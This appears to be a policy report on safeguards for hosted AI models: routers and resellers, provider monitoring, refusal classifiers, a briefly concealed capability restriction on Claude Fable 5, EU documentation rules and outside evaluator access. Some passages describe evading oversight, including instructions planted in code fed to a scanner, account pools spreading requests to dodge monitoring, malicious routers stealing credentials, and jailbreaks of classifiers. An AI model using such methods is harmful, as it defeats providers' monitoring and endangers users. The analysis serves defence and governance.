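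Monitoring has also caught operations early. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages. Anthropic removed the agency's account before the network had built a genuine audience. Anthropic could act this early partly because a model provider can see propaganda while people are still writing it, whereas a social media company usually sees it after publication.

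A provider sees only the work done on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a network of fraudulent dating apps, it shared its findings with other AI companies, because the operators had used those companies' models for the work that did not involve talking to victims.

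## Cloud platforms, resellers and applications that pass access on

Many developers reach a hosted model through an intermediary, so when a provider bans an account, it may be cutting off a company with thousands of customers. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sell several companies' models alongside their own computing power. Routers offer hundreds of models through one account, and gateways manage the traffic between a company's applications and the models they use. Resellers simply sell access on, with or without permission.

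### From the student to the provider

Developers can chain these services. In an example from its documentation, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sends a request through its gateway to OpenRouter, a large router, which passes it to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. If the chemistry tutoring company copied this setup, a student's question would go through three companies before it reached OpenAI.

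Microsoft points out that without a gateway, each application has to handle its own retries when a model is busy, and may need more control over individual clients than the model's service offers. Workato's *Model Gateway* stores the provider's credentials and gives each application a separate access key with its own usage limits, so an application that leaks its key doesn't expose the provider's credentials. But a gateway can also leave the provider knowing less about who is sending requests.

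The user's identity is the information most easily lost. Workato's gateway can identify which application sent a request, but it signs in to the provider with the stored credentials. Unless someone along the chain adds a safety identifier, the provider sees only one customer, and OpenAI can suspend the whole router over suspicious cybersecurity requests from a few users.

Misuse is also harder to judge in a large account. An attacker's 200 suspicious requests would make up half the traffic of an account that sends 400 requests, but only 0.02% of the traffic of a router that sends a million. A provider that acts on the share of suspicious requests would miss the attacker on the router, while one that acts on the number would keep flagging large routers even when nearly all their users are honest.

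The logs are split between companies. The provider may store the prompts, while the router has the payment details and IP addresses. Some gateways also choose a model for each request. Workato's can base the choice on the request's complexity. The easy and difficult parts of one attack could therefore go to different providers without the attacker planning it, and neither provider would see all the requests.

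Automatic routing can also change which safeguards apply, because the application names a route rather than a model. A change to the routing rules can move its users to a model with weaker refusals or different classifiers. Where customers can adjust a filter, as on Microsoft's cloud, a reseller's setting may apply to everyone who buys from it. For example, the tutoring company could end up with the loosest violence setting because a reseller wanted fewer complaints.

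A platform's copy of a model developer's rules can also go out of date. Databricks, a data platform, has a copy of OpenAI's usage policies in its documentation, and the newest entry in that copy's changelog is from October 2025. A customer who read only this copy would miss the rule OpenAI has since introduced for intermediaries.

### A feature or direct access

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". An application does not need approval just because it uses a model to power its features, so the tutoring app is exempt as long as it offers chemistry lessons and not a general connection to GPT-6 Astra. In 2022, OpenAI stopped registering every application, and this rule brings approval back only for companies that pass access on.

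The distinction makes sense because a feature limits what users can do. The tutoring company writes the system prompt, chooses the settings and can reject questions unrelated to chemistry. A router's customers write their own system prompts and build their own products, and the company running the router may know nothing about the people who use those products.

A writing app that lets users choose a model, edit the system prompt and ask about anything comes close to giving them direct access, even if the company calls this a feature. The policy does not define "directly", so a company planning such an app would be wise to ask OpenAI before launching it.

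Some intermediaries may already have permission. Under OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), existing agreements still apply, including any express permissions in them. That probably helps large platforms with negotiated contracts more than small routers that signed up under the standard terms.

### What approved intermediaries must do

OpenAI published the rule on 21 October with a statement listed on its *Safety* page as *Broad access through consistent standards*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with what they find, and keep enforcement consistent across their services.

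Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, explains that an intermediary can't remove the safeguards in the model itself, but that key management, logs and investigations work through a router only if its operator cooperates.

Huxiu interprets the enforcement duty as requiring that a user banned by one router can't continue at another. That would close an obvious gap but be hard to do with safety identifiers alone. Each router creates its own codes, so two routers may scramble the same email address differently and send OpenAI codes that don't match. To recognise the user, the routers would have to agree on a common method or share customer information. A shared blacklist would also give up some of the privacy that the scrambled codes protect. EconoTimes' wording supports a narrower duty, in which each intermediary enforces the rules consistently across its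 own services.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI also says it will base its decisions on documented behaviour and risk, keep them proportionate, and reconsider a restriction if the company makes meaningful changes. These principles are sensible, but the usage policies contain no criteria for approving an intermediary and no deadline for a decision, so a router that depends on OpenAI's models can't know whether it will be approved or when OpenAI will decide.

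Anthropic has also changed its rules, with a different emphasis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that an update in force since 12 November clarifies which people and businesses Anthropic's regional restrictions cover. Intermediaries complicate these restrictions, because a provider that sees only a router's address can't tell which country the user is in.

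### Three routers

Huxiu considers OpenRouter the router most likely to pass OpenAI's review. It offers more than 300 models at the providers' prices and charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. The payments company Stripe announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion, so OpenRouter should be able to afford investigators.

The Chinese technology executive Fu Sheng launched EasyRouter in May 2026. It offers more than 40 models at a 15% discount. Fu says it connects through official channels and is a certified partner of Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud. Huxiu thinks this would make it one of the companies that can apply.

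b.ai, launched the same day by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, has a harder problem. It had more than two million users by early July and attracts them partly with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu argues that anonymity is incompatible with OpenAI's demand for accountability, and that b.ai must either change substantially or give up GPT models.

A blockchain wallet has a stable address, which a router such as b.ai could turn into a safety identifier without knowing the owner's name. But anyone can create another wallet for free, so a banned user can return within minutes. b.ai could make this harder by requiring a deposit or limiting what new wallets can do, though for the most dangerous models it would probably still need to check who its users are.

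### Serving clients with loosened safeguards

An intermediary can do more damage when the provider has loosened the safeguards on the intermediary's account. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must therefore apply again for each service or product they offer to customers. Anthropic sorts these offerings by how much control the customer gets.

In a managed service, the member's staff use Claude and review the results. The customer receives only the finished work and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The six-person penetration-testing firm could apply for this if its testers ran Claude themselves and gave each client a report. The firm would have to describe how the service runs and who operates the model, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

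In a constrained product, customers use software the member built for defensive security, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner that checks a customer's code and lists its flaws could qualify. Anthropic accepts these products only for Defense Access, the lowest of its three tiers, and only with data retention on. The testing firm therefore couldn't sell an automated tool that writes exploits, even if customers had no way to enter prompts.

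Every other product for customers is unconstrained, including any that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic lists this category as "not yet available" without giving a reason, probably because whoever writes the prompts also benefits from the loosened safeguards. If the firm put a chat window on its website and 1,000 clients used it, they would all have access to the model without being vetted, even though Anthropic had vetted only six testers and limits Red Team Access to 75 approved users.

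These categories are clearer than OpenAI's distinction between a feature and direct access, because a company can check whether its own product lets customers write prompts or read the model's output. But a product can be less constrained than its designers intended. A code scanner, for example, has to give the model the customer's code, and a malicious customer could put instructions for the model in that code. Anthropic asks how customers interact with the product, and it should also test what happens when a customer tries this.

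Serving customers without approval breaks the programme's terms and can get a member removed. Members that use Anthropic's developer console can keep customer traffic in a separate workspace with the standard safeguards. On a Team plan, the loosened settings apply to the whole organisation, so Anthropic tells members not to use that plan to serve customers until they have approval.

### One approval on several clouds

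A customer that Anthropic has approved may still find that its access depends on where it buys the model. Anthropic's help page for the programme lists these routes:

| Route | Tiers available | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | All | Link its Amazon account |
| Amazon Bedrock | All, but currently only with an exemption from data retention | Get the exemption, or wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
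| Claude Platform on Google Cloud | All | Link its project |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | All | Link each project, accept a safety addendum and share data with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | All | Deploy a Claude model, then link its subscription |
| Other platforms powered by Claude | Defense and Red Team | Get an enrolment link from the platform |

Linking a cloud account to an approved company restores some of the identifying information that the intermediary hides. Anthropic approves the company, but requests through a cloud platform arrive under a cloud account number. To link the two, the applicant has to complete a setup step inside the cloud account, which shows that it has administrator rights there.

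Google's Agent Platform also requires the customer to switch on a setting, for every model and location the customer uses, that shares data with Anthropic. Presumably Anthropic could not otherwise review the traffic of the people for whom it has loosened the safeguards.

Bedrock has the strictest limit because it doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. For now, only organisations exempt from Anthropic's data retention can use the programme there. A Bedrock customer without that exemption can't get the looser settings, even if it is willing to let Anthropic's staff review its flagged requests.

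The limit comes from Bedrock's software, so the same customer can still get all three tiers without an exemption through Claude Platform on AWS. But a bank that has built its systems around Bedrock may need months to move. Anthropic says it is working to open the programme to more Bedrock customers, and it plans to admit those that use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for monitoring data that stays in the customer's own storage.

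OpenAI also decides who gets looser safeguards when customers buy through Amazon. Its terms for trusted cyber access put Bedrock customers under a separate services agreement, but they must still fill in OpenAI's form and get its approval. This arrangement is good for sensitive uses because the cloud platform can handle billing and computing without having to judge whether a penetration-testing firm is genuine.

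### Resold and stolen access

Other resellers sell access without asking for permission. Huxiu describes "account pools", collections of accounts whose usage allowances a reseller sells to its own customers. The accounts are stolen, leaked or bought as discounted subscriptions, and some resellers also register accounts in bulk or split one subscription among many people. Access from these pools costs 5% to 30% of the official price. Sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, advertise unlimited use for 44.9 yuan (about $6) a month.

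When a reseller sells access through a stolen API key, the key's owner is billed at the official price for what the reseller's customers use. If the reseller charges 10% of that price, a customer who spends $10 leaves the owner with a $100 bill. The owner may also lose its account because of what those customers did with it. The harm can go well beyond money, as in the two long hacking campaigns that Anthropic traced to stolen keys.

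Account pools also make monitoring harder because they can spread one user's requests over many accounts, making that user look like many customers, whereas an ordinary router combines thousands of users into one account. The reseller has no reason to send honest safety identifiers, so the provider has to link the pooled accounts itself, as Anthropic does to find distillation campaigns.

Buyers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official endpoints with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell the same models. Huxiu reports that the shadow services performed up to 47.21% worse and that their safety behaviour was unpredictable. In 45.83% of tests, the answers did not match the characteristic pattern, or "fingerprint", of the model the service claimed to use.

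One service advertised GPT-5 at OpenAI's full price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini and appeared to supply a different model. The fingerprints suggest that a different model wrote the answers in many cases. This is a simpler explanation for the poor performance than Huxiu's, which is mainly that resellers limit each request and add their own processing.

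When a reseller substitutes another model for the one it sold, none of the hosted model's safeguards apply. A school that thinks it has bought access to GPT-5 gets none of OpenAI's refusal training, classifiers or monitoring, because its students' questions never reach OpenAI. A researcher who tests GPT-5's refusals through such a service will publish results about a different model.

An intermediary can also attack its customers. According to Huxiu's summary, *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid routers bought through Xianyu and Shopify shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. The 17 were only 4% of the routers tested, but a developer whose coding agent runs whatever a router returns could lose everything on the machine.

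The provider's output classifier can't stop a router from changing the model's answer, because it checks the answer before the router does so. Developers have to protect themselves by using a router they have reason to trust and limiting what their agents can do without permission.

OpenAI's approval rule makes selling direct access without approval a breach in itself, so OpenAI no longer has to prove how a reseller got its accounts. The rule will not stop people who already trade in stolen accounts, since they are unlikely to apply. OpenAI could also help buyers by publishing a list of approved intermediaries. The school could then check a seller before paying, and an honest router would gain a public listing from going through review.

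### Common standards and small companies

The main argument for common standards is that attackers can choose their route. Suppose ten routers carry equal traffic, nine of them catch 90% of misuse, and one catches 20%. If attackers picked at random, the routers would catch 83% overall. But if all the attackers know about the weak router, they will use it, and the rate will drop to 20%. Improving that router would then stop more misuse than improving the other nine.

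But much of the cost of meeting a standard is fixed. A router that charged OpenRouter's 5.5% fee and sold $100,000 of credit a month would earn $5,500 before expenses, which would not pay for one full-time investigator in San Francisco. At $10 million a month, it would earn $550,000 and could afford a small team. Huxiu expects the approval requirement to protect approved large routers from new competitors.

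OpenAI now decides which businesses may keep selling its models, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Routers make it easier for customers to leave, since they can switch from GPT to Claude or a Chinese model by changing one line of code. Businesses that sell OpenAI's models may also compete with members of the official partner network it started in June 2026 for companies that build and sell products based on its models (OpenAI, 2026).

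Huxiu suggests that money is a large part of OpenAI's motive, because cut-price resellers take revenue from it. It speculates that OpenAI licensed routers rather than banning them because they reach customers it can't easily serve and will now do some of its monitoring. Lost revenue is a good explanation for action against account pools, but a poor one for reviewing OpenRouter, which charges the official price. Safety is a stronger explanation there, because a router with millions of users and no way to single out an attacker leaves a gap in monitoring.

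OpenAI could close most of that gap without putting the full burden on small companies. For ordinary models, it could ask a small router only to attach reliable identifiers, record which customer each one belongs to, and suspend a customer when OpenAI reports misuse. OpenAI, which already has the staff, would do the investigating. It could reserve full review for routers that want the most capable models or looser safeguards, where one missed attacker can do much more harm.

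## What documentation tells developers about the safeguards

Suppose a student asks the chemistry tutoring app a question and gets a blank screen. The student may have asked for something dangerous, a classifier may have misjudged an ordinary question, or the provider's servers may be overloaded. The app's developer should handle each case differently, but can tell them apart only if the provider has explained what its responses mean.

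### What a refusal looks like

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier refuses a request on the company's API, the developer gets a successful response rather than an error. The response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, usually with a category and a short explanation. Software that checks only for errors would treat this as an answer and show the user an empty box. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the developer should discard the text that has already arrived.

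| Category | What triggers it | Charged if the model wrote nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Possible help with malware or exploits | No |
| Biology | Possible help with dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Possible help with building competing models | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| General harms | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

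Developers need to know the category of a refusal because the remedies differ. They can usually retry a harmless request on another Claude model. But Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for requests refused as reasoning extraction, and the developer's own system prompt may be the cause. If the tutoring company tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer, every student could get refusals until the company rewrites that instruction.

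The cause may also be text the user didn't type. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A student could set off the biology classifier by attaching a textbook chapter on toxins to an innocent question.

Anthropic charges for three kinds of refusal to discourage large-scale attacks on its safeguards. It chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates, though it doesn't publish the rates. The charge is a weak deterrent to anyone using short prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused 400-token request costs 0.4 cents, so 10,000 attempts would cost $40. At the same price, a biologist whose conversation had grown to 200,000 tokens could pay about $2 for a single mistaken refusal.

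### Defaults, changes and what developers must add

In Anthropic's own apps, most blocked Fable requests go to an Opus model automatically, unless the user turns this off. On the API, developers have to set up the fallback themselves. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for each category or name up to three of their own choosing.

Each response includes the name of the model that answered, but a developer can still miss a fallback to the weaker model. A marker shows the first fallback, but for about an hour afterward, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model without a marker. Anyone measuring the quality of Fable's answers has to check the model name on every response.

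Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Until those clouds received the update, the same question to the same model could get a different result depending on where the developer bought access. Other changes come with a new version, such as Fable 5.1's looser limits on searching for software flaws. Developers should therefore repeat their tests when a provider announces a classifier change, as well as when they move to a new model.

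Developers also need to know which protections the provider leaves to them. OpenAI lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misaligned behaviour among its own safeguards. It advises developers to add moderation and human oversight, and to follow separate guidance if their users include minors, as the tutoring app's do. Developers can request moderation scores with the model's answer, so a small company doesn't have to build a filter from scratch. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that the moderation tool's latest update improved accuracy across 40 languages.

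### Why a training file failed

Microsoft and OpenAI give customers very different explanations when they reject a fine-tuning file. Microsoft's sample message names the types of harm found, such as "hate_fairness, self_harm, violence", and asks the customer to fix the data. Ayala (2025) received a more detailed message from Microsoft, described in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. It listed "violence (70)", where 70 is apparently the number of offending examples, and had a field for the line numbers of samples.

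OpenAI's general notice of an unsafe training file doesn't specify the type of harm. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer whose data had almost all passed OpenAI's public moderation tool asked whether the fine-tuning check was stricter or added up the risk across the whole file. Either would explain the rejection, but the notice didn't help the customer decide between them.

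Telling developers which harm was detected doesn't always enable them to fix the problem. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a file in which Microsoft found violence, though OpenAI's public moderation tool had not flagged it. Cohen knew to look for violence but had no reliable way to find it.

Ayala, by contrast, needed a way to request an exemption, which a more precise message would not have provided. The organisation was building a classifier and needed the violent examples to train it. Microsoft had already approved it to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval did not cover the check on training data.

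### The dilemma of disclosure

In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone replying for OpenAI said the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was working on more specific ones. That person then looked up the customer's fine-tuning job and could tell which entries in the file were at fault, so OpenAI had details that would have helped the customer but left them out of the standard message. The discussion ran until December 2024. *Fine-tuning blocked* records that customers training GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, still received the general notice.

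Precise information helps honest developers correct mistakes and helps attackers adapt, but some details are much more useful to one group than the other. The category of harm is the easiest detail to justify disclosing. Someone who deliberately uploads violent text already knows it is violent, while the tutoring company may not know that the system has misclassified its lesson on explosives.

Telling developers the line numbers of flagged examples is harder to justify. It would let an honest developer remove three bad examples from a file of 5,000 without discarding the rest, but it would also show an attacker which disguised examples the check had caught and, by elimination, which it had missed.

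Exact thresholds and test questions are the most dangerous details to publish, because an attacker could use them to adjust a model until it just passed. Honest developers need them less. If the tutoring company's model fails a self-harm test, the company can improve how the model responds to distressed students without seeing the questions. Withholding the questions also makes a pass more meaningful, because developers can't train a model to pass those questions while it still fails on others.

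Microsoft and Anthropic usually name the category but keep the exact threshold private. Anthropic has published diagrams of the "safety margin" in Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, but they don't show where the boundaries are. OpenAI publishes results from its own model evaluations and names the failed category when it rejects a finished fine-tuned model, but its notice about training files doesn't name a category. Adding one would help honest customers a good deal and give most attackers very little information.

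Vagueness also makes it harder for the provider to find its own mistakes. A customer who is told only that a chemistry lesson failed a check can't report that the check mistook it for "violence".

### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, listed three areas in which classifiers would send requests to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

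Fable 5's 319-page system card described a fourth restriction, on building the most advanced language models. It covered work such as designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many computers. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a small fine-tuned addition to its weights. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but developers couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

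Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other companies that might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would also work against people willing to break those terms.

Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but it could affect a large share of those organisations' traffic. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the restricted requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of their answers. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the percentage, but an AI developer could still have received many weakened answers without knowing it.

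### What developers objected to

Some critics opposed the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. He expected this to increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would hold back people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

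The secrecy also harmed people whose requests Anthropic never interfered with, because researchers couldn't tell whether a bad answer from Fable 5 was an ordinary mistake or deliberate. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reports that friends of its author who worked on AI safety hesitated to use the model at all because they couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to cutting-edge models for his work in an "under the table fashion".

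The essay also argued that hiding false positives would leave Anthropic with less information about them and little incentive to make its classifiers more precise. Users had helped Anthropic refine its earlier classifiers by complaining about mistaken blocks, but they can't complain about a block they don't know about. Anthropic could also widen the restriction later without anyone outside noticing. One commenter's experience after the policy changed suggests that users could miss a hidden block. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 while the commenter was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the answer was so good that the commenter wouldn't have known without the notice.

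There is a real security argument for silence. A visible refusal shows attackers that an attempt has failed, so they can change the prompt and try again, while a slightly worse answer gives them much less to work with. The essay's objection is that if silence protected so well, Anthropic would presumably have used it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous and where it was already relying on visible safeguards.

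### The apology and the new notices

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. In a fuller statement on 11 June, reposted by frb in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic explained that it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Visible safeguards took longer to make robust, it said, because people can probe them. It warned that users would see more mistaken blocks while it improved the classifiers, and told them how to report these.

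On the same day, Anthropic rewrote the relevant part of the system card and recorded the change in its changelog. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now describes the restriction, like the others, as a classifier that blocks the request or sends it to an Opus model. The card still mentions that early prototypes of the first version caused repeated reasoning failures, though Anthropic says it had dealt with its main concerns before the launch. This gives some support to the researchers' worries, since it shows that an intervention meant to limit one ability can disrupt the model in other ways during development.

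Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called Anthropic's reasons for the restriction "fully legitimate" but described the concealment as a serious mistake. The second view is more convincing. A company may decline to help its competitors, but customers who pay for its best model need to know when they are getting something less.

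A government order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, and the notices continued after it returned in July. Today, users of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 see a message when a request goes to another model, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the request or choose a weaker model. API customers receive the category of the refusal, including "frontier_llm" for the restriction that was once hidden.

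By September, Anthropic counted this category among those with the lowest false positive rates. Within three months, it had evidently made the visible classifier precise enough to start charging for its refusals. The original case for keeping the restriction silent was therefore mostly that it allowed an earlier launch. Anthropic could have delayed the restriction, or the model, until a visible version was ready.

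### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes some documentation compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The information must give these downstream developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include:

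- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- the release date, architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

Providers must keep this information up to date, but they may protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They must give regulators more detail than they give developers. The European Commission's AI Office can request the computing power used for training and the model's energy consumption, neither of which is on the list for downstream developers.

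The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a standard form. Providers that sign it promise to publish contact details for requests and normally to answer a downstream developer's request for further necessary information within 14 days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. For the most powerful models, signatories also promise to publish summaries of their safety reports where these are needed to manage serious risks. They may remove details that would make their safeguards less effective, so they can keep exact classifier thresholds secret.

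Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, one of those models, about seven months before that deadline.

Annex XII does not mention error messages or classifiers, and it does not require a notice each time a safeguard changes an answer. A provider that entirely concealed a policy of deliberately weakening some answers would probably break Article 53, because such a restriction is surely a limitation that developers need to understand. But Anthropic had described its policy in the system card and hidden only its effect on individual answers, so it might have met the EU's documentation rules even though developers could not tell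 which answers it had weakened.

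## Access for outside evaluators and safety researchers

Most of the safety results in a model's documentation come from the company that sells the model. Outside evaluators can check these results. Two are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI. Others are independent organisations, such as METR, which measures what models can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue goals of their own. An ordinary customer account doesn't give evaluators enough access for this work.

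### Why evaluators test a model twice

Suppose an evaluator leaves a hosted model's safeguards on, asks it to break into 100 practice networks, and sees it succeed once. Two things determine that result:

success rate = share of attempts the safeguards let through × share of those the model can complete

An evaluator has to turn a model's safeguards off to measure its skill, and leave them on to measure how much they stop. One model might complete half of the 2% of attempts its safeguards let through, while another completes 2% of the half that get through. Both succeed 1% of the time, but a jailbreak that worked on every request would raise the first model's success rate to 50% and the second's only to 2%.

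The model may still refuse harmful requests with the classifiers switched off, so for the first test evaluators also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a commercial model can hide its capabilities, and that a customer's usage limits may leave evaluators with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

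For the second test, evaluators need to face the same safeguards as customers but with extra information, such as the classifier's scores. A customer whose request is blocked can't tell whether it scored 0.51 or 0.99 against a threshold of 0.5. An evaluator who sees the scores can find the subjects on which the classifier is least certain and report them. This partly makes up for the evaluator having perhaps a week to test, when an attacker has no deadline.

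### A test with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest test of this kind. It has stronger security than an earlier simulation that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in.

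GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

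The conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also stresses that it disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. But anyone who fully bypasses those safeguards, or takes over an account with loosened settings, gets a model that can cheaply break into a fairly well-protected network.

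In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Those results alone would make Astra look like the safer model, although AISI's figures alone would make it look more dangerous. Both sets of results are needed to show that Astra is harder to misuse but would do more damage if misused.

### Tests with the safeguards on

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI both tested Claude Fable 5 with its safeguards on. CNAS reported that AISI had a jailbreak for long automated tasks within days. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers thought both the original and the revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

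These findings are compatible, because specialists can bypass safeguards after a few days even when those safeguards are much stronger than a rival's. CAISI's favorable verdict is hard to use because it includes no number and the public learned of it from the company whose product was evaluated. An estimate of the hours or money needed for a bypass would let customers compare models.

Estimates based on human testers can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A provider that judges its classifiers by how long people take to beat them may overestimate how well they withstand automated attacks.

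Government testers often know more about the safeguards than an attacker would. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI details such as safeguard designs, known weaknesses and classifier scores. A bypass found with this help doesn't prove that an outsider would find it as quickly, but the provider can still fix it.

### Three aspects and three levels of access

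Shevlane's idea of structured access covered everyone who uses a hosted model. In a 2023 report, Bucknall and Trager applied it to researchers and asked which functions they needed beyond those customers get. The report distinguished sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it, and noted how little anyone knew about which functions would be most useful.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues developed this into a taxonomy that separates three aspects of access, partly because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

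Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds the ability to fine-tune the model and a partial view of its internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access exposes all of the internals, including activations and gradients (how a small change to each weight would change the result).

**Model information** covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safety measures. Even a little of this information can help evaluators. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Without that confirmation, METR could not have known whether OpenAI's staff had seen something worse.

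**Time** is often the scarcest resource for outside evaluators. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The taxonomy combines these into three access levels, each of which includes the one before:

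| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and reasoning text, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, subjects in the training data, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling algorithms, classifier responses | Evaluation methods, tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
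| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives evaluators far more than a customer account does, including a version of the model that was not trained to refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies today. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access to a closed model, but they relied on public information, and companies may share more access than they disclose.

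The three aspects can only partly make up for one another. Token probabilities help an evaluator who is short of time because they give reliable results from fewer samples. But a hidden trigger in the weights is very hard to find from the outside, no matter how much documentation the evaluator has.

The suggested uses are partly circular, because a company is supposed to choose the level based on how risky the model is, which is what the evaluation is meant to find out. If the company wrongly classes an update as minor, AL1 may not reveal the mistake. It would be safer to start every new model at AL2 and use AL1 only for small updates to a model that outsiders have already tested in depth.

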